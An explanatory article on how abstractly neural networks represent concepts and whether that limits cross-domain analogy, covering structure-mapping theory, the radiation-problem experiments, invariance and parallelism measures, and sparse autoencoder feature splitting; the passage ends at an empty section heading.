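# How abstractly neural networks represent concepts, and whether that limits analogies between distant domains

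## Concepts, levels of abstraction and analogy

A concept lets a person treat many different things as one kind of thing. Two breeds of dog, a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" all fall under one concept. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and translation software, form something comparable as they learn from data, which they represent as patterns of numbers. Some of these patterns appear only for one word or one kind of input, while others recur across many words, languages and pictures. How general the patterns are may affect whether a network can carry an idea from one field to another, as people do when they reason by analogy. Relevant research comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and from the psychology of analogy, whose central theories and experiments go back to the early 1980s.

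### What a network computes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, combines them using weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and passes new lists to the next layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network keeps a separate list for each position. Each list starts as the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Later layers add to it, so halfway through the network the list for "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from the list for "bank" in a sentence about loans. The list that a network computes at one layer for one position is called an activation. It may hold thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions.

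Attention heads move information between positions. A head is a component of a layer that assigns a weight to each position it can draw on and copies information from those with the largest weights. Given the text "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to", a head at the last position can copy information from the position of "Tokyo" that the network needs to continue with "Japan".

Many interpretability researchers work on the assumption that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space. Suppose $h$ is an activation and $v$ is a vector of length one that stands for "dog". The dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of $v$ to $h$ makes it stronger. One activation can have large components along many directions at once, so the activation for "poodle" might have components along "dog", "animal" and "curly".

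Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, compares ten mathematical languages for concepts and concludes that vector spaces handle similarity and simple analogies well, but leave open how concepts combine and how a system reasons with them. For example, adding the vectors for "sun", "attracts" and "planet" gives the same sum whichever body does the attracting.

Researchers use three basic methods to find out what activations contain and what they do.

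Linear probing tests whether a network's activations contain information about a property. A researcher collects activations for inputs with and without the property, then trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in an easily extracted form, though the network may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether an activation causally affects a network's output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from the other, and checks whether the output changes. If an activation from a question about the capital of France makes the network answer "Paris" to a question about Italy, that activation carried something the answer depends on.

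Steering is an intervention in which a researcher adds a vector, often a concept direction, to a network's activations during a single run. If adding the "dog" direction makes a model mention dogs in an unrelated story, the direction has some influence on what the model writes.

### Levels of abstraction

More abstract concepts leave out more detail and cover more cases. A particular grey poodle is a dog, and a dog is an animal. "Dog" leaves out the grey coat and also covers terriers, while "animal" leaves out the bark and also covers trout. A representation that changes from one poodle to the next is at the lowest of these three levels. One that is the same for every dog but different for cats is at the middle level.

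Besides the examples of a concept, the wording can vary ("dog", "hound"), as can the language, the format (a plain sentence, a list of examples, a multiple-choice question) and the modality, which is the kind of input, such as text, images or sound. A representation's level of abstraction is how far it stays the same through such changes. This property is called invariance, and it has a formal definition and several competing measures. A representation can be abstract in one respect and narrow in another. For example, a direction that responds to every breed of dog, but only in English text, is abstract across examples but not across languages. A single activation can also represent "this poodle", "dog" and "animal" together, and the level that matters is the one later layers use.

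Relations can also be represented at different levels of abstraction. Hot and cold differ in temperature, and big and small differ in size, but both pairs are opposites. A network could store "hot goes with cold" as an isolated fact about two words. It could also have a single representation of "opposite" that applies to both pairs, to the French *chaud* and *froid*, and to pairs absent from its training data.

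People often conflate abstraction, generalization and analogy. Shani defines abstraction as extracting what a set of instances have in common, generalization as extending an already acquired concept to new instances, and analogy as mapping the structure of one domain onto another. A system that recognises an unfamiliar breed as a dog has generalized, but this doesn't show whether it could draw an analogy between a fortress and a tumour.

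### Analogy as a mapping of relations

The standard account of that last ability comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She starts by observing that a good analogy does not depend on how many features two things share. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would be just as good if their shapes differed.

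Gentner's theory describes a person's knowledge of a domain as a set of objects and statements about them. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as YELLOW(sun). A relation is a statement about two or more, such as REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). Some relations connect other statements, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve", and she calls these higher-order relations. An analogy explains one domain, the target, by comparing it to a familiar one, the base. To interpret the analogy, a person pairs the objects of the base with those of the target, discards the attributes and tries to apply the base's relations to the target.

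Her main example compares the hydrogen atom to the solar system, an analogy that goes back to Rutherford's model of the atom. Physics has since abandoned the idea that electrons orbit the nucleus, but the example still works as an illustration. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planet to the electron, so "the planet revolves around the sun" becomes "the electron revolves around the nucleus". The attraction between the two bodies also carries over, but the sun's yellow color does not.

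That rule is not enough, because some relations also get left behind. The sun is more massive than the planet, and it is hotter than the planet. The first relation carries over to the atom and the second does not, though they have exactly the same form. Gentner explains this with what she calls the systematicity principle: people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution hang together, as the equation for the solar system shows:

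$$F = \frac{G\,m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s$$

Here $F$ is the force between sun and planet, $G$ the gravitational constant, $m_s$ and $m_p$ their masses, $R$ the distance between them, and $a_s$ and $a_p$ their accelerations. If the planet were the heavier body, the sun would have to revolve around it, and if the attraction were weaker, the distance would be greater. A matching set of equations holds for the atom, with electric charges in place of the masses in the force term. Temperature appears in neither set, so the equations don't connect "hotter than" to the other relations.

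The theory also distinguishes analogy from other kinds of comparison. When someone says that another star system is like ours, both attributes and relations carry over, and the comparison is one of literal similarity. When someone says that a sunflower looks like the sun, only attributes carry over. When someone says that the atom is a central force system, the base is a purely relational structure, with a "central object" and a "peripheral object" in place of the sun and a planet. Gentner calls this last kind an abstraction and treats its difference from analogy as a matter of degree. As the objects in the base lose their particular attributes, an analogy gradually becomes the application of a general law. Analogy lets someone use an abstract structure while still holding it in a concrete form.

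Near analogies, between situations that look alike, come to mind easily because the objects, the relations or both can remind a person of the other situation. In a far analogy, the situations share only their relations, so the objects do not help. Gentner conjectured that comparisons may therefore be less useful for explanation the more easily they come to mind, because similar situations share so much that people cannot tell which similarities matter.

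### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had already measured the difficulty. They used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution, which few people think of unaided, is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that they add up where they meet.

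Before they tried the puzzle, some participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. He splits his army into small groups, which converge on the fortress from all sides at once. In one experiment, participants had the story in front of them and were told that it might help. Of these, 76% proposed the converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8% of those who saw no story.

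The next experiment tested whether people would make the connection themselves. Participants memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of recall, and then received the radiation problem. Of those told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 of 12 (92%) found the solution. Of those not told, 3 of 15 (20%) did, and two of those three gave only partial answers and said they had not thought of using the stories. The groups were tiny, but the gap was large, and both groups had recalled the fortress story about equally well. Most people without the hint failed because they did not notice that the story was relevant, not because they had forgotten it or could not apply it.

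These results separate three stages that the word "analogy" tends to blur:

- Retrieval is bringing a relevant case to mind.
- Mapping is matching its parts to those of the present case, with army for rays and fortress for tumour.
- Transfer is using the match to produce something new, here the idea of dividing the rays.

With the hint, participants no longer had to recall the story unprompted, and most could apply it to the problem. Later work reduced this contrast but did not eliminate it. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) estimated that typically about 75% of people solve the radiation problem when given the story and a hint, 30% when given the story but no hint yet, and 10% without the story, so perhaps 20% make the connection on their own. In their own experiment, students whose textbook had covered the radiation problem were asked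 some days later how to mend the filament of a sealed lightbulb with lasers. Without a hint, 81% found the converging solution, compared with 10% of students who had used other textbooks. Holyoak and Koh thought this was most likely because a laser resembles an X-ray far more than an army does. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe the same pattern across the wider literature, where novices in statistics or programming often use one example to solve the next, but do so much less when the two problems come from different domains and look unlike each other.

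The level at which people represented the story also mattered. Gick and Holyoak supposed that every analogy has a best level of abstraction, at which the two cases correspond most fully. In detail, the fortress and the tumour do not quite match, because the mines would destroy the army itself, whereas the rays would destroy the tissue around the tumour. At a slightly more abstract level, a full-strength attack along one path is impossible in both cases, and the mismatch disappears. If the description is too abstract, nothing useful is left. One participant, who had read a version in which the general learns of an unmined road, concluded only that the general had new information and so perhaps the doctor might get some too, which is true but does not help treat the patient.

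A suitable abstraction also seems to help people notice analogies. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, studied whether people form a schema, an abstract outline of a type of problem and its solution, from concrete cases. According to Holyoak and Koh, people who compared two stories about converging forces solved the radiation problem more often than people who had read only one such story, even before any hint. The result fits the idea that a representation at the right level of abstraction makes a distant case easier to find. But Holyoak and Koh caution that someone who has formed the schema can apply it directly, without recalling either story, so the experiment does not show that one particular case brought another to mind.

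### Three ways the level could limit a network

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models that hold so much human knowledge had not made discoveries by connecting pieces of it. One possible answer is that their concepts are at the wrong level of abstraction. If a network's patterns for siege tactics are tied to the vocabulary of war, and its patterns for radiotherapy to the vocabulary of medicine, nothing in the network represents them as similar. If the patterns are too general, the network may be like the participant who learned only that new information helps. But "the wrong level" could describe different faults, and each would produce different experimental results.

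**The abstract representation is missing.** The network has learned about fortresses and about tumours, but it has no pattern for converging weak forces that is common to both. A probe trained on one domain would then fail on the other, though this would be only suggestive, because the network might hold the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. A toy experiment shows that a network can learn facts without learning the structure they share. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on two sets of invented entities with the same pattern of relations. They then asked for the counterpart of an entity whose pairing the network had never seen, as in asking which part of the atom corresponds to the sun. The networks first fitted the training facts, then learned to chain facts together, and only later,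 under some conditions, learned to find counterparts. With too few kinds of relation, or with 90% of the pairings held back from training, they never learned to find counterparts. The experiment used twenty invented entities, a much simpler setting than medicine or warfare, so it establishes only that this kind of failure can happen.

**The representation exists but does not affect the output.** A probe finds the shared pattern in the network's activations while it processes the radiation problem, but the answer depends on something else, perhaps on which treatments usually follow the word "tumour" in the training text. Patching would reveal this, because replacing the part of the activation that carries the shared pattern would leave the answer unchanged.

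**The network has the pattern and can use it, but the radiation problem alone does not activate it.** This most closely parallels the participants who had memorised the fortress story but never thought of it. A probe would find the pattern when the prompt mentions the general but not when it describes only the patient. Adding the pattern by steering should then have the same effect as Gick and Holyoak's hint, leading the network to produce the converging rays without any mention of a fortress.

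## How the abstraction of a representation is measured

Invariance has a short formal definition. Let $x$ be an input, $f(x)$ the activation (or some part of it) that a network computes for $x$, and $t$ a change that preserves the concept, such as translating a sentence about a dog into French. The representation is invariant if

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

for every input and every such change.

The changes that count depend on the concept, since swapping a poodle for a trout preserves "animal" but not "dog". A network that computes zeros for every input satisfies the equation, so a useful representation must also differ between inputs whose concepts differ.

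Trained networks satisfy the equation only approximately. A language model has to predict the next word, and after a French sentence that word is probably French, so its activations must encode the language as well as the topic. Training also doesn't directly push activations to be identical. If the activations for "dog" and *chien* differ slightly, later layers can treat them alike without making the output worse. Researchers therefore measure how close a representation comes to invariance.

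### Comparing similarities between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether inputs that share a concept also produce similar activations. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it in neuroscience as a way to compare brain scans with computer models without knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which spot in the brain. *Representational geometry* explains that this works because RSA compares tables of similarities, and both tables have one row and one column per stimulus.

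Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, applied the method to attention heads in four language models. For each head it has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts and record the head's output at the last position. They used 1,050 prompts, which illustrated seven relations (such as antonym, cause and effect, or singular and plural) in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.
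2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts. It is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The results fill a similarity matrix.
3. Build a design matrix of the same size, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a relation, whatever their format, and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, between the two matrices, using the entries below the diagonal so that each pair counts once. The score is high if the pairs that share a relation are also the most similar pairs.

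Four invented prompts show how this works. Two illustrate antonyms and two illustrate plurals, and each relation appears once as an open-ended question and once as multiple choice.

| Pair of prompts | Design matrix | Similarity in head A | Similarity in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Plural open, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
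| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Antonym open, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Head A groups the prompts by relation and scores $\rho = 0.83$, while Head B groups them by format and scores 0. Head A's score is the highest possible here. The maximum is below 1 because the design matrix contains only ones and zeros, which creates ties that the similarities cannot reproduce. With seven equally common relations, only about 14% of pairs share a relation, and the maximum drops to about 0.6. An RSA score that looks modest may therefore be close to the best possible.

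Real attention heads fall between A and B. Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. The resulting vectors grouped mainly by relation, but vectors from prompts of the same format type still formed a loose cluster, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55.

A high RSA score requires clustering, with all the prompts for one concept close together and far from the rest. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) point out in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, a study of monkeys' brains, that if the points within each cluster differ only by noise, nothing downstream can read any variable except the one that defines the clusters. If a model represented "antonym" this way, that representation would contain no information about whether to answer in English or French.

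Bernardi and colleagues describe an alternative in which the four combinations of two variables sit at the corners of a square. The two variables run along adjacent sides, so both remain readable. RSA gives this arrangement only a middling score. In the example above, a square centred on the origin would score 0.5, because each prompt is as similar to the one that shares its format as to the one that shares its relation. Changing the format moves the points but leaves the step from one relation to the other the same, and parallelism measures this step.

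### Comparing directions across contexts

To measure parallelism, a researcher takes the difference between two concepts in each of two contexts and compares the two differences. For "dog" and "cat" in English and French text, the vectors are

$$u_E = f(\text{dog, English}) - f(\text{cat, English}), \qquad u_F = f(\text{dog, French}) - f(\text{cat, French}),$$

where each $f$ is an average over many inputs. The parallelism score is the cosine between them:

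$$\alpha = \frac{u_E \cdot u_F}{\|u_E\|\,\|u_F\|}$$

With more than two contexts, researchers average the cosines over all pairs of contexts. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) extends the score to variables with more than two values by scoring each pair of values and averaging the results.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. In English, "dog" is at (3, 1) and "cat" at (1, 1), so $u_E = (2, 0)$. A linear classifier trained on the English points puts its boundary halfway between them, so it outputs "dog" whenever the first number is above 2.

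In the first case, the French "dog" is at (3, 4) and the French "cat" is at (1, 3). Then $u_F = (2, 1)$ and the cosine is $4/(2\sqrt{5}) \approx 0.89$. The English classifier was trained without French inputs, but it classifies both words correctly because their first coordinates, 3 and 1, are on the correct sides of its threshold of 2.

In the second case, the French "dog" is at (2.5, 5) and the French "cat" at (2.5, 3). Now $u_F = (0, 2)$ and the cosine is 0. The English classifier labels both as dogs because they have the same first number. A classifier trained on French could separate them by the second number. The network distinguishes dogs from cats in both languages, but along different directions, so a classifier trained on one language can't distinguish them in the other.

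The score can also be negative. If the French "dog" were at (1, 4) and the French "cat" at (3, 4), the cosine would be −1 and the English classifier would get every French input wrong.

A high cosine does not guarantee transfer, however. Move both French points in the first case three units to the right, to (6, 4) and (4, 3). The cosine is still 0.89, but both now lie beyond the English boundary, so the classifier calls both of them dogs. The direction carries over and the threshold does not. This is why Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, first centre the activations of the new context at the midpoint between its two classes. They then show that the error rate of a classifier trained in context A and tested in context B is approximately

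$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_B\|}{2\sigma_B}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_B$ is the spread of the context-B activations along the classifier's direction. The formula assumes that this spread is roughly bell-shaped. If the two classes lie four standard deviations apart, so that $\|u_B\|/2\sigma_B = 2$, the error is about 2% at $\alpha = 1$, 16% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 50% at $\alpha = 0$.

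Researchers can also test transfer directly by training a classifier on some conditions and testing it on others. Bernardi and colleagues call the resulting accuracy cross-condition generalization performance, and they define a variable as abstract when this accuracy is higher than it would be for randomly placed points. High accuracy on new trials from the training conditions does not show that a variable is abstract, because with enough neurons a linear classifier can achieve it for almost any grouping of randomly placed points. That classifier would still perform at chance on conditions left out of its training.

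*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) found both outcomes in recordings from the human hippocampus. There were shared directions for a person's own position, the position of the prey they were chasing and the point they were looking at. But a classifier trained on gaze did no better than chance on the position of the prey they had not chosen, and the directions for gaze and the unchosen prey were close to orthogonal.

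### How training aligns concept vectors

Yang and colleagues also worked out when training makes concept vectors parallel in a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers, each of which only multiplies its input by a matrix. The data are red and blue squares and circles, and $\alpha$ is the cosine between the square-minus-circle vector for red shapes and the one for blue shapes.

Let $s$ be $+1$ for a square and $-1$ for a circle, and let $c$ be $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. The average activation for each of the four classes can then be written as

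$$\mu(s, c) = g_0 + s\,g_S + c\,g_C + sc\,g_{SC}.$$

The vector $g_S$ is the effect of shape, $g_C$ is the effect of colour, and $g_{SC}$ is their interaction, the part of the shape effect that reverses when the colour changes. Subtracting circles from squares gives $2(g_S + g_{SC})$ for red and $2(g_S - g_{SC})$ for blue. If $g_S$ and $g_{SC}$ are at right angles, as the theory assumes, the cosine is

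$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|g_{SC}\|^2}{\|g_S\|^2}.$$

So the two vectors are closer to parallel when the interaction is weaker compared with the effect of shape. The same calculation gives a ratio $\nu_x$ for the inputs and a ratio $\nu_y$ for the targets (the outputs the network learns to produce).

During training, each component of the activations grows at a rate that depends on how strong that component is in the inputs and in the targets. After long training, the network's ratio settles at $\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}$, whatever its initial weights. For example, if the inputs have $\nu_x = 1$ (an alignment of 0) and the targets have $\nu_y = 1/4$ (an alignment of 0.6), the network ends with a ratio of 1/2 and an alignment of 0.33. If the targets are clean labels that give shape and colour separately, $\nu_y$ is 0 and the vectors become perfectly parallel, even when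 the inputs are badly misaligned. A network trained to predict the next word doesn't get such clean labels.

The deeper the network, the more the targets influence its last hidden layer relative to the inputs. With $L$ hidden layers, the last one reaches the ratio $\nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\,\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}$. In the same example, its alignment rises from 0.33 with one hidden layer to 0.50 with four and 0.55 with nine, approaching the targets' alignment of 0.6. Within one network, the alignment changes gradually from its value in the inputs to its value in the last hidden layer. Extra depth raises the last layer's alignment when the targets are more aligned than the inputs and lowers it when they are less aligned.

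Alignment can also rise and then fall during training. If shape is stronger than the interaction in the inputs and targets combined, its effect grows first, and the vectors become more parallel than they will finally be. The interaction's effect then grows, and alignment falls. The smaller the initial weights, the closer alignment gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. If training stopped while alignment was near 1, the network would look perfectly abstract, although further training would make it less so.

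The exact solution covers only two binary concepts in a network without nonlinearities, the steps that let real networks compute more than a single matrix multiplication can. Yang and colleagues extended the theory to very wide two-layer networks with two kinds of nonlinearity. Neither kind ever made concept vectors more parallel, and both usually made them less parallel. With ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, how parallel the vectors were depended more on the inputs and less on the targets, so even clean labels did not guarantee parallel vectors.

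Some of the predictions held in more realistic networks. In small image networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes, alignment was greater in deeper networks and in later layers. In Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, the researchers removed the nonlinearity just before the layer they measured. Alignment rose for all 18 concepts they tested across pairs of languages, and probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them. The average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the predicted effect than for its practical importance.

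If the theory carries over to language models, it suggests that a concept like "attack from many sides" would have one direction in both war and medicine only if it made a similar difference in both fields, either to the text the model reads or to the words it learns to predict. The shared structure of the fortress and tumour problems would not be enough if the words that express it differ.

### Abstract geometry and inference in language models

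Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested whether this kind of geometry is associated with better performance. Their task resembles the one Bernardi and colleagues gave to monkeys. On each trial, a model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5 and a wrong one earns nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, all the correct answers reverse without warning, so the model must infer from the outcomes which of two hidden contexts it is in.

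After a reversal, a model that represents the context can infer from one surprising result that the other three answers have reversed too, whereas a model that learns each word separately has to relearn all four. Zeng and Wang therefore measured accuracy on the first new word after each surprise, and labelled a session "inference present" if it was significantly above chance. The open models they tested were 11 versions of Llama and Qwen, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models showed inference more often than smaller ones, but people showed it more often than the models.

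In the sessions with inference, accuracy jumped from near zero on the first trial after a reversal to about 80% for the models and over 90% for people. Part of that jump follows from the method, because the same trials were used to classify sessions as inference present. Evidence from the activations is more independent.

The model's representation of the words barely differed between the two kinds of session, with a parallelism for word identity of 0.95 without inference and 0.97 with it. Its representation of the context differed more. With inference, the context's parallelism across words was 0.50 rather than 0.41, and a classifier trained to recognise the context from some words and tested on others was 85% accurate rather than 75%. The difference was clearest in the last third of the layers. The models that adapted quickly therefore had a direction for context that depended less on the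 particular word, though 0.50 is far from parallel.

Zeng and Wang then intervened in two ways to test whether the link was causal. They first trained the models to predict the answers and outcomes in other sequences from the same task, which used different nonsense words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 76%, and parallelism for the context, in an analysis of all layers together, rose from 0.48 to 0.64. Performance improved and the geometry became more abstract, but the training could have caused each change separately.

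In a second, opposite intervention, Zeng and Wang trained the models only to make their difference vectors parallel, with no reward for predicting answers. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%, and accuracy on the first new word after a reversal rose from 45% to 63%. When they applied this training only to the lower layers, the gain in accuracy was about 5 percentage points and not statistically significant, compared with 17 points for the middle layers and 21 for the higher ones.

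This is the paper's strongest evidence that the geometry helps, but the models may have benefited from learning to separate context, correct response and outcome, whether or not the directions were parallel. The training procedure used the true values of these variables on each trial to compute the difference vectors. Training with the same labels but without requiring parallel directions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

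### What the scores cannot show

A score covers only the contexts the researcher chose, so an antonym vector that still works after a change of format is little evidence about the link between siege tactics and radiotherapy. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Zeng and Wang, for instance, tried all 24 ways of pairing four conditions with four others and kept the highest parallelism, which raises the score even for randomly placed points. They corrected for this by comparing their scores with those of scrambled data.

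Something other than the concept can also produce a high score. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that classifiers transferred better across conditions as animals learned a task, as expected if the animals were forming an abstract representation. But signals for preparing a movement or expecting a reward could have produced the same improvement, and the researchers needed a second experiment to distinguish between the explanations. Similarly, when two contexts call for the same next word, a direction they share in a language model may represent that word rather than the concept.

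A high abstraction score does not show that the network uses the representation. In Zeng and Wang's sessions without inference, a classifier could recognise the context with about 90% accuracy before the next word had appeared, even on conditions left out of its training. The models therefore held the information in a fairly general form, yet they did not apply it reliably after a reversal. Opiełka and colleagues found that the attention heads that encode a relation most consistently across formats mostly differ from those that drive the model's answers. Only an intervention such as patching or steering can show whether a network relies on a pattern.

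## Features at several levels of detail

The measures in the previous section start with a concept that a researcher has picked. Sparse autoencoders instead break activations down into thousands of directions, called features, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. Some features respond to a single word, and others respond to one idea in many languages. This difference depends partly on the network and partly on the autoencoder's settings, mainly the number of features it can use.

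### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few features. Given an activation $h$, it computes a strength $z_i$ for each of its $m$ features and then adds the features back up:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

Training sets the matrix $W$, the vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, and the directions $d_i$, each of which has length one. The set of directions is the dictionary, and $m$ is its size. Because of the ReLU, a feature either contributes something or is inactive. Training minimises

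$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions drop the penalty and allow a fixed number of active features instead.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Each dictionary had an average of only 35 to 44 features active at a time. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, or by having a language model read them and write a description.

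### Why a larger dictionary returns narrower features

Suppose a network's activation for a comma is $g + c$, where $g$ is a direction for "punctuation mark" and $c$ is a direction for "comma". The activation for a full stop is $g + s$ and for a question mark $g + q$. All four directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. Three dictionaries could represent these activations as follows.

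| Features for punctuation | Squared error | Active features per mark | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, for the average of the three marks | 0.67 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Four: "punctuation mark", "comma", "full stop", "question mark" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Three: $g + c$, $g + s$ and $g + q$, each scaled to length one | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

If the dictionary has room for only one punctuation feature, that feature is general. With more room, the three specific features reconstruct the activations as well as they would with the general one added, at a lower penalty, so training favours them. The general feature then disappears from the dictionary, an effect called feature splitting. The network has not changed, and the direction $g$ is still part of all three features, any two of which have a cosine of 0.5. But a researcher who looked through the dictionary would find no feature for "punctuation mark"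 and might conclude that the network has no such concept.

Leask and colleagues describe a case from earlier work by Anthropic. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, this feature split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

Sometimes the general feature remains but is inactive on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose the dictionary has room for two punctuation features and commas are very common. One feature can represent commas alone, as $g + c$, and the other can represent the remaining marks. The second feature would then look like "punctuation mark" but be inactive on commas. Activating it on commas too would not reduce the error, and would use two active features instead of one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, because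 the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small transformer trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "her" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the matching feature was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature. Anyone relying on the larger dictionary could wrongly infer that the network did not treat Lily as a female name.

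To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues used a task with a known answer: identifying a word's first letter from its activation. They trained a linear probe on the activations, then picked the features that seemed to track each letter and counted the words those features missed. Accuracy varied widely between dictionaries, and none matched the probe. The network therefore represented the first letter in a general form that the dictionaries only partly recovered.

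The same task measures splitting. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), a letter counts as split if adding another feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score combines the share of words found with the share of detections that are correct.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss so that general features have to survive. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Every one of them has to reconstruct the activation unaided:

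$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| h - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i\Big) \Big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes. If the comma feature belongs only to the larger dictionaries, the smallest dictionary must reconstruct commas without it, so the general feature in that dictionary has to be active on commas too. The comma feature then only needs to add what is specific to commas.

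A nested dictionary trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 features in total, with smaller dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features inside it. With an average of 40 active features, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary of the same kind. It needed an average of one feature per first letter, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. In the children's stories model, a nested dictionary had a feature that covered female names without gaps, as well as separate features for Lily and Sue.

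The nested autoencoder reconstructed the activations slightly less well (70% of the variance rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the same features are not guaranteed to reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity. The researcher also chooses the nested sizes, which still influences which features count as general and which as specific.

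### No single right size

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). They tested ordinary dictionaries, not nested ones.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a small dictionary of features is complete by adding features from a larger one, a method it calls stitching. In GPT-2, adding features from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768 sometimes improved the reconstruction. Other additions made it worse, because the smaller dictionary already had a similar feature and the same information was counted twice. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries therefore miss some concepts entirely,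 as well as describing others coarsely.

To test whether features could be split into simpler parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four broader ones. The parts of the Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. These broader directions resembled the features of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. The sums explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Still, a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

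So small dictionaries missed some features, and large ones contained features that could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task, although they studied only two fairly small models. Bussmann and colleagues found that nested dictionaries have fewer features that overlap in this way, but this does not make them canonical either.

The results suggest that changing the tool while keeping the network fixed can show whether a feature's level of detail comes from the network or from the dictionary used to find it. If a "punctuation mark" feature turns into a "comma" feature when the dictionary grows, the level comes from the dictionary. If a linear probe can detect the general concept directly in the activations, or if intervening on one pattern changes the network's behaviour across many words or languages, the level comes from the network.

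### Features shared across languages, images and tasks

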